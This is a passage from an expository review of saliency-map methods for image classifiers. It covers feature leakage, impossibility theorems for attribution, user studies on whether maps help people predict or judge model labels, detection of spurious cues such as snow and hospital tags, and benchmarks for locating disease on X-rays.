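Plain gradients pass the weight test but may still fail to mark the evidence in a given photograph. To check, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) adapted retraining in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients in one copy of a dataset and only those with the smallest in another, trained a new network on each, and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking would give a difference of about zero.

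For ResNets on two collections of photographs, the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the label better than those with the largest whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept. Results for simpler networks were mixed. The pixels with the largest gradients predicted better on photographs of house numbers, but the two sets did about equally well on pictures of clothing. Gradients were much better indicators of which pixels predict the label in networks with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small alterations designed to fool it.

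To find a cause, Shah and colleagues built images from two blocks stacked in random order. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other held a meaningless square pattern. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blacking out the meaningless block almost never changed a prediction, but their gradient maps highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit.

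In feature leakage, the map of one image also highlights places where the evidence lies in other images. This provably can happen in a simplified setting with a very wide network, where the gradient is equally large in every block of the image where the signal could have appeared and zero in blocks where it never appears.

The gradients are still correct, but it is a mistake to assume that a large gradient marks where the evidence is. It may mean that a digit in that position would have mattered. Adversarial training reduced the leakage in these experiments, but it changes the network, so it can't fix the map of a classifier already in use.

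### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues show how a map can be correct by its own definition and still be one that cannot be used to answer a practical question. They apply to methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that inputs that don't interact are scored separately.

Three models with a single input show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the current input is 1:

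| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising the input slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |

Completeness requires the score to be 1 in every row. The problem also occurs in larger models, because linearity means that adding functions of a thousand other pixels doesn't change this pixel's score.

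Now suppose someone has to decide from the score whether the output is rising or falling. All they see is a 1, so whatever rule they use treats both models alike. If it says "falling" 30% of the time for the falling model, it also says "falling" 30% of the time for the rising one. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a falling model, and specificity is the chance of correctly clearing a rising one, both in the worst case. The theorem says that

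$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit, which is what "no better than guessing" means here. The phrase doesn't mean that the scores are random or that every user will be wrong half the time.

The proof requires a model flexible enough to behave differently near the image than farther from it, and a baseline that isn't confined to the image's immediate surroundings. Ordinary neural networks and an all-black baseline meet these conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of very simple curves that doesn't meet them, and found that the score still had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the curves.

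The theorems don't apply to linear models, whose weights most methods recover correctly. They also don't apply to plain gradients when the question is about a small enough change, or to methods that lack completeness, such as Grad-CAM. But methods the theorems don't cover can still fail. In tests with changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes beat guessing on tabular data, but every method tested was close to guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they didn't measure how well a map identifies a whole region.

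The theorems also don't rule out running the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten pixels that might contain a watermark and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which changing the pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A model that reacts more sharply needs more runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. This approach is therefore better for testing a specific suspicion about a small region than for surveying the whole photograph.

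## What people can work out from a map

Even a faithful map explains nothing until someone reads it, and the tests of faithfulness leave the reader out. When researchers ask whether a map makes a model understandable, they may mean any of four things:

- People can predict the model's output on a new input.
- People can tell which label a map belongs to.
- People can tell whether the model's label is right.
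- People feel satisfied with the explanation or trust the model more.

A person can do one of these tasks without being able to do the others. Someone who knows that a classifier labels every snowy photograph "wolf" can predict its labels without being able to tell a wolf from a husky. A dog breeder can spot a wrong label without knowing anything about the network. Rudin's critique applies most directly to prediction, because a person who knew how a network reaches its labels should be able to predict the next one.

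### Predicting the next output

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a photograph. For each of 14 test photographs, participants studied 12 similar ones along with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported one that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each of the 12 examples, made with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, but nobody saw a map of the test photograph.

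Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time and those without maps 55.1%, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both groups did worse than someone who answered "yes" every time, who would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 test photographs. The published figures imply that nearly all of the gain came from photographs that the network got wrong, mainly those in which it missed the animal. Accuracy on those rose from about 30% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. This breakdown is tentative, because Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design can't support comparisons between kinds of photograph.

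The maps did change what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. With maps, 84% of the features they named were things a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline. Without maps, the figure was 55%, and people mentioned the background and colours more often.

Noticing the legs was not enough to predict the output. Someone who notices them still can't tell whether the network will find a horse whose legs are half hidden, how far its score will fall, or whether a visible mane will make up for the loss. Alqaraawi and colleagues add that brightness and contrast may affect the result, although no single region contains them. When the network misses a cat, the map is also nearly empty because it marks only the evidence the network found, so a reader can't see what was missing.

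Maps helped much more in some parts of a larger experiment by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of about 240 for each of three classification problems:

- The classifier told huskies from wolves, but relied on the snow or grass in the background.
- The classifier told two plant families apart by their leaves, which people can't easily do from the leaves' shape.
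- The classifier told kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused.

In each of three rounds, participants saw five new examples, which were photographs with the classifier's labels, and then predicted its labels for seven other photographs. One group saw only photographs and labels. Six groups also each saw one kind of saliency map with the examples, but not during the tests. An eighth group served as a control, in case any extra picture makes people more attentive. It saw saliency maps in the older sense, which mark eye-catching regions without using the classifier. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the classifier's labels were wrong, so recognizing the animals did not help participants predict the labels.

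The scores below are each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, so 1 means that the maps made no difference:

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
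| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. In the last test, the Grad-CAM group predicted 84% of the labels correctly, compared with 63% for the group without maps. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves, but none of the maps helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues found that the regions highlighted in the fox maps looked very similar for the two kinds of fox. Across all the methods and problems, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The fox maps were not noticeably less faithful by the deletion test, nor were they more complicated, judging by how well the image files compressed. Colin and colleagues conclude that the maps probably failed because they show where to look but not what to look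 for.

This is good experimental support for Rudin's distinction between where and what, but it comes from only three problems, which also differed in the network, the subject and how well people did without maps. The leaves are a less clear case, because maps helped even though the evidence there also lay in fine detail. Presumably, people could see the difference for themselves once the maps highlighted the veins or the edge of a leaf.

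Real saliency methods have faults, so a poor result might come from a wrong map rather than from the limits of maps in general. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with artificial data and a simulated classifier. Each curve contained a peak or a dip among random wiggles of similar size. The label was "A" for a peak and "B" for a dip, and a heatmap marked where the peak or dip was. Even a perfect heatmap gave only the location, so participants had to work out what to look for there.

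The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more, with the heatmap still visible. For three of the four groups, Baer and colleagues had shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it only partly covered the peak or dip:

| Overlap of heatmap and feature | Average accuracy | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
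| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55%. People did little better than guessing with a heatmap that was still mostly in the right place.

The average for perfect heatmaps obscures large differences between participants. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues point out that an abstract pattern is hard to put into words, so some people may have known more than they could say. Even so, predicting labels well doesn't prove that someone can explain the model. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so we can't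 tell from it how much a perfect heatmap helps.

### Telling which label a map belongs to

If a saliency map explains a particular label, people should be able to work out the label from the map. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested this on a classifier's mistakes. They showed online workers a photograph with its correct label, told them that a program had labelled it as something else, and asked them to pick the program's label from five options. The other four options were random ImageNet labels. Some workers also saw five saliency maps, one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from different versions of Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a fixed-size set of pixels that keeps the label's score as high as possible.

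The maps made people worse at the task. In the first experiment, workers with maps were right 73% of the time and those without maps 81%, but the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions and kept the workers separate. The gap was about the same, 63% against 73%. Shen and Huang had sorted the mistakes by their apparent cause:

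| Apparent cause of the mistake | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong label looks like the right one | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The network saw only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The network labelled another object in the scene | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The scene often goes with the wrong label | 18 | 59% | 41% |

The remaining six photographs had doubtful correct labels. Only the two losses were statistically significant.

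Part of this pattern makes sense. If a photograph contains several objects, a map can show which one the network labelled. If the network mistook one animal for a similar one, the map just highlights the animal, so the viewer learns nothing new. That explains why the map doesn't help, but not why there was a loss of 18 percentage points. The loss on scenes is also surprising. For example, the network labelled a photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no curtain, and a map that highlighted the surroundings should have been a clue.

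Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may have been poor, that the format may be hard to read, or that the methods may work badly on images that the classifier gets wrong. The maps may also have distracted workers, who had five extra pictures to interpret and were paid five cents per photograph. Because all the maps appeared together, we can't tell which method did the harm. The random options also left the maps little to add, because when one option resembles the object and the other four are unrelated to it, people can find the answer without knowing anything about the network.

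*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) made the choice harder by hiding the names of the labels. Its 19 studies had 50 online participants each. In the main task, participants saw a photograph and four explanations, each for a different label, and picked the one they thought belonged to the correct label. For heatmaps, they also picked the one they thought belonged to the label the model had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

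One set of heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and the other from BagNet, a model that collects evidence for each class from small regions of the image. BagNet's heatmap is part of its calculation, because the model adds up the values on each class's heatmap and predicts the class with the highest total. The results for photographs of 200 bird species were:

| What participants looked for | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
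|---|---|---|
| Correct label, when the model was right | 71% | 46% |
| Model's label, when the model was right | 69% | 50% |
| Correct label, when the model was wrong | 26% | 32% |
| Model's label, when the model was wrong | 54% | 30% |

With BagNet, participants only had to pick the reddest heatmap, but they did so at most half the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps for the leading classes look alike to the human eye. Even when a heatmap records the calculation exactly, the label can depend on a difference in the totals that is too small to see in the picture.

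Grad-CAM did better with birds, but on ImageNet photographs participants identified the model's label only 48% of the time when the model was right and 36% when it was wrong. In Bilgiç and colleagues' study, 200 people guessed which object a heatmap was for, with the advantage of seeing the objects' names.

The HIVE studies also covered ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, two classifiers that compare a photograph with patches of training images, called prototypes. ProtoTree arranges these comparisons in a decision tree. On birds that the models labelled correctly, participants picked the right explanation 54.5% of the time for ProtoPNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree. Both scores were above chance but below Grad-CAM's 71.2%.

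The main difficulty seems to be that people and models judge similarity differently. Participants' ratings of how alike two image parts looked had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06) and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. Participants could follow the logic of a decision tree, answering 86.5% of the questions about a simple example correctly, but they couldn't see the resemblance on which each step depended.

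Kim and colleagues had to simplify these explanations a good deal, leaving out most of ProtoPNet's technical details and asking ProtoTree's users to judge only the last two steps of a path of up to ten. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the models' activation values and separates the prototypes by class, although many of these models do not. It also objects that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. Colin and colleagues argue that complexity is a property of an explanation, so simplifying some methods more than others makes the comparison unfair. A test that met both objections would show people much more information, but the full ProtoTree overwhelmed participants in Kim and colleagues' pilot studies.

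### Telling whether the model is right

A doctor or a birdwatcher may care less about how a model works than about whether to accept its label. In another HIVE task, participants saw one prediction at a time, with its explanation but without the label's name, and said whether they believed it. For birds, the results were:

| Explanation | Believed when right | Believed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% |
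| BagNet | 76% | 58% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. But this task had no group without explanations, so some of that trust may be a habit of saying yes. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, participants expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only 43% of the photographs. Half of those participants had seen no maps.

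Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether a classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence score, and one group saw nothing else. Some also saw a Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation map. Others also saw a heatmap from a program that finds the main object in a picture without consulting the classifier. The last group also saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours, the training photographs of the predicted class most similar to it according to the network's late features.

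| Shown in addition to the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly, and the researchers had altered the remaining third to fool it. On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM or the classifier-free heatmap, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or nearest neighbours than with the confidence score alone.

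The results look better for maps under more ordinary conditions. Nguyen and colleagues also analysed the results without the altered photographs, weighting the rest by how often each kind occurs in the full collection. On ImageNet, a program that accepts any label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps scored about 6 to 8 points above the program. But these included people whose heatmap was made without the classifier, so the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the network. On dog breeds, the program was right 81.1% of the time, more often than people with heatmaps. Only people with nearest neighbours did better, at 82.9%.

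Nearest neighbours can give people some information about what the classifier responded to, which a map leaves out. When the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, Grad-CAM highlighted the bird, as it would have done for a correct label. The neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. With dogs, the comparison can mislead laypeople, because the neighbours may belong to a breed they can't tell from the right one. The comparison also teaches people more about lorikeets than about the classifier, so someone can correctly reject the label without knowing why the classifier produced it.

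Expertise didn't obviously make the maps more useful. Five machine learning researchers who used Grad-CAM averaged 68%, and six who used nearest neighbours averaged 77%, though these groups are tiny. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024) compared several kinds of explanation and also found that nearest neighbours improved decisions most. In that study, explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong label or trust a correct one.

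The usual scores for saliency maps were poor predictors of how accurately people judged a classifier's labels. A map can outline a dog accurately without helping a viewer judge whether the predicted breed is right. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three measures of how well a map locates the labelled object, including the Pointing Game. The strongest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. Kim and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship.

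### Satisfaction, trust and confidence

People can be confident in a wrong reading of a saliency map. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with printed captions. Depending on the network, the captions were always accurate, sometimes wrong or always random. The researchers then tested the networks on photographs without captions to estimate whether each one relied more on the picture or the caption.

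Fifty online workers then looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps of two of the networks. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to each network, and how confident they were in their ratings. Workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Both networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, but workers rated the caption as more important for the network with accurate captions.

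This result is worse for maps than it may seem, because the caption and the object were in separate places, and maps should be best at questions about location. The choice of methods may partly explain the result. Pixel-level maps often mark the sharp edges of printed letters whether or not the network needs them. People shown Integrated Gradients maps also performed near chance in Achtibat and colleagues' border experiment.

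Researchers often skip such tests and ask people what they think of a map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, by Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), 65 graduate students who had worked in computer vision for at least a year rated gradient maps from three versions of a network on a scale from 1 to 5. One version had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one had adversarial training plus a step that smooths the feature maps inside the network.

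| Training | Gives enough information | Makes me trust the label | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

These large, statistically significant differences show that the students found the smoother maps easier to read. They don't show that the students understood the networks any better, because Bhusal and colleagues didn't ask them to predict a label or spot an error. One student praised a smoothed map because it "better matches the object", but a program can produce a map that does this without using the classifier.

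The students put the least trust in the maps from the most accurate network. On the two collections that supplied the photographs, the network with ordinary training was right about 90% of the time and the other two about 80%. The students weren't necessarily mistaken, because adversarial training had made those two much harder to fool with altered images, but their ratings can't have measured how often each network was right.

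Baer and colleagues compared participants' ratings with their predictions. With perfect heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap 37% did, although their predictions were barely better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly didn't correlate with it when they weren't. A feeling of understanding is therefore least informative when the map is wrong, and someone looking at a real saliency map can't tell whether it is.

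Participants in a study by Kim and colleagues rated their own understanding at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 once they learned how well they had done. They also said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it, which was 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for a high-risk use such as driving. They said they would give up accuracy for explanations, even though the same explanations often hadn't helped them recognise errors.

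Ratings are good evidence of which displays people find readable and would choose to use, and the high ratings for ConEx's lists of concepts are evidence of this kind. Readability matters because an unreadable map is unlikely to help anyone, however faithful it is. But only a test with right and wrong answers can show whether people have learned anything about the model from a readable map.

### Why the results differ

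Contradictory results are common in this field. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that saliency maps can improve people's performance, but quite often make no difference or do harm. According to the journal version (2025), the outcome depended strongly on how accurate the AI was and what researchers compared the maps with, and surprisingly little on the explanation itself.

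The classifier's accuracy may affect whether maps help people because a map can make them more likely to accept any label, right or wrong. Suppose a map carries no information about errors but raises acceptance of every label by 10 percentage points. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, people gain 8 points on the correct labels and lose 2 on the wrong ones, so their accuracy rises by 6. If the classifier is right on only a third of the test images, as in Nguyen and colleagues' full experiment, the same map lowers their accuracy by about 3 points. People in that experiment did accept more labels when they had an explanation, except for those with the classifier-free heatmap. A map that only makes people accept more labels can therefore seem informative in a study where most labels are correct.

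Training also matters. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study saw 15 examples and could test a rule such as "snow means wolf" on new photographs. Shen and Huang's workers judged photographs of unrelated things, so they had little chance to learn any rule. But training can't explain why maps helped with huskies and not with foxes, because participants saw the same number of examples for both.

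The maps probably helped more with the huskies because knowing where the network looked was enough to work out its rule. A viewer who sees the snow highlighted in one photograph after another can put the rule into words and apply it to the next one. With the foxes, the maps highlighted parts that both animals have, and the viewer still had to discover what about those parts the network used. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference, because people without maps predicted about 60% of the labels for both the huskies and the foxes, which left equal room for improvement.

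## Finding spurious cues, in the laboratory and the clinic

The snow in the husky and wolf photographs is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. The main defence of saliency maps is that in cases like this, a map can show that a model relies on the wrong thing, even though the map doesn't explain the label.

As the coloured digits showed, a saliency map can reveal a spurious cue only if the cue sits apart from the legitimate evidence. Somebody also has to look at a map of an image that contains the cue and recognise the highlighted area as something the model shouldn't use. And the method must not highlight that area when the model ignores it, or there will be false alarms.

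### Snow, source tags and hospital markers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained the best-known husky and wolf classifier badly in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 10 of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

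That is a large change, but the study had no comparison group that only looked at the photographs again, and almost half of the students had thought of snow without help.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found cues that nobody had planted when they applied Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source, and the maps of those photographs highlighted the tag. The classifier stopped labelling the photographs "horse" when the researchers erased the tag, and it labelled a photograph of a car "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it. A second model, a deep network, used the padding at the edges of some pictures as evidence for "aeroplane".

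Their procedure matters as much as the examples. Thousands of maps are too many to study one by one, so they had a program group the maps of a class by visual similarity, and then inspected the groups. A group of horse maps that were all bright in the same corner stood out even to someone who had never thought about source tags.

CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives a similar example from medical imaging. A model correctly labelled a brain scan as containing a tumour, but the map, from a method called ReX, marked the patient's eyeball instead of the tumour. CHAI describes this as a common flaw in brain-imaging models and one reason developers now remove eyes and skulls from scans before training.

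In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks trained on X-rays of infected and uninfected patients that came from different sources. The networks classified new X-rays from those sources almost perfectly but were much less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the text markers that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray to tell left from right. The drop in accuracy had already revealed a problem, and researchers could use the maps to look for possible causes.

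Rudin herself cites a case of this kind as a warning against proprietary medical models. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia and other conditions on chest X-rays, and noticed a network responding to the word "portable" printed on the image. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the word is a clue to how sick a patient is likely to be, but not to what is in the lungs. Rudin adds that the problem could not have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even with an explained black box. She thus largely grants the premise of the debugging defence, that explaining a black box can expose spurious cues.

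A printed word is easy to spot on a heatmap, but a portable machine may also leave traces that are harder to see there, such as changes in the contrast of the whole image and the position of the patient. A network could use those traces even after someone has cropped out the word. Because they aren't confined to one part of the image, the map would highlight the chest, as it should for a sound diagnosis.

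### A planted background

These are success stories, and researchers rarely publish cases where a map missed a cue. To find out how often maps work, researchers have to plant a cue. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put birds on a background of sky and dogs on a background of bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell them apart. When shown only sky or bamboo, the network chose the matching class 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

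The maps revealed the spurious background cue. For each of 15 methods, Adebayo and colleagues compared the map of a whole photograph with the same method's map of the background alone, ignoring the area of the animal. The similarity index ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. A stricter comparison used an ideal map that marks the whole background evenly and the animal not at all. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on this comparison, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. Those two had the highest scores on the easier comparison, so they look like the best or the worst methods depending on which comparison is used.

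Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the network's labels and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. The median ratings were:

| Map | Sound network | Network that relied on the background | Network trained on wrong labels |
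|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Most testers noticed that the maps of the background network did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, the median was the same for this network as for the sound one. Testers firmly rejected the networks with other defects, such as a reset top layer, because the labels were visibly wrong, and they seldom mentioned the maps.

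That is a problem for the defence, because a spurious cue is dangerous when the labels look right. A network that relies on the source tag will label most horses correctly until it is given photographs without tags. Until then, people would have to detect the cue from the maps alone, and the testers treated the maps as weak evidence. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show how much the maps added to the testers' doubt.

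Maps were also of little use for finding mislabelled training photographs, another common debugging task. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the maps for a mislabelled image with those from a network that had learned its correct label. The similarity between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method.

### Cues nobody suspects

The testers knew what a dog classifier should look at, but an engineer who receives a finished network may not know that the training X-rays came with hospital tags. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a small tag with hospital initials, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

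They also checked that the networks really used the cue. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images it had labelled as something else changed more than 85% of the labels to the class paired with the cue. They counted it as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

With an image that contained the tag, the maps of the faulty networks did mark it. But so did the maps of the sound ones. The figures below are the similarity between each map and an ideal map that marks nothing except the tag:

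| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, sound | Knees, faulty | Knees, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, gradient maps from the network that ignored the tag matched the ideal map slightly better than maps from the network that depended on it. Someone who saw only one of these maps couldn't tell which kind of network had produced it. Similarly, in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, the presence of a watermark affected the maps far more than whether the network had learned to use it. A bright tag is therefore a reason to investigate a network, but it doesn't prove that the network depends on the tag.

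The background blur was even harder to reveal, and every method did poorly at it even when the researchers knew the blur was there. This is to be expected, since blur is a property of a region rather than an object in it.

A map can't highlight a spurious cue in an image that lacks it, so it can reveal the fault only by looking odd in some other way. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of ordinary images from a faulty network and a sound one, and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the fault. The similarity scores for guided backpropagation, 0.64 to 0.75, support this conclusion. The scores for the other three methods were only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. Those maps did differ, but an engineer usually has no sound version of the network for comparison, and maps from two sound networks might differ as much.

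*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to this part of the study, argues that similarity scores of this kind are hard to interpret and can't be compared across types of explanation, and proposes a measure that can be. By that measure, explanations often contain information about a spurious cue that nobody has specified, but in a form that people mostly can't see. The two papers are compatible, because a program that compares many maps might detect a fault that a person looking at one map would miss, much as sorting the horse maps into groups exposed the source tag.

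Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated a dog classifier for use on the same scale from 1 to 5. Half of the design involved a warning that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a class, and lists of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were:

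| Shown with the predictions | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty network, and it did so only when they had been given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when people use them, which is right if the aim is to keep a faulty model out of use. But this slightly understates the maps' effect, because people who saw them gave the faulty network a 3, while people who saw only predictions gave it a 4. The maps made people doubt the network somewhat, but not enough to make them reject it. TCAV is also limited, because users can test for a concept such as "hospital tag" only if they have already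 thought of it.

### Locating disease on scans

Medicine is the kind of high-stakes use Rudin has in mind, and clinics already rely on these maps. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that practices using AI to read chest X-rays also use saliency maps for quality assurance. When the map highlights a shadow in the lung, a radiologist takes this as a sign that the program found the same shadow.

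That check requires the map to highlight the disease when the model has detected it. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. One group of radiologists outlined each abnormality, and a separate group provided the human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven located disease significantly worse than the radiologists did. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small or complicated shapes, which a tired reader is also most likely to miss. It did better when the network was more confident.

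Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight methods with networks trained specifically to locate disease. Venkatesh, Mutasa, Moore and colleagues made a similar comparison with radiologists on X-rays of bones and joints. Both studies treated a map's brightness as a prediction of which pixels are abnormal, and scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect map scores 1, and a map of random numbers scores about the share of pixels that are abnormal, so the rows below aren't comparable with each other:

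| Task | Saliency maps | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining a collapsed lung (Arun) | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404, trained network |
| Finding pneumonia (Arun) | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596, trained network |
| Finding bone and joint abnormalities (Venkatesh) | 0.438 to 0.590 | 0.816, average radiologist |

Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate disease train a network for that purpose. This advice seems sound, but such a network needs training images on which experts have marked the disease, and these are expensive.

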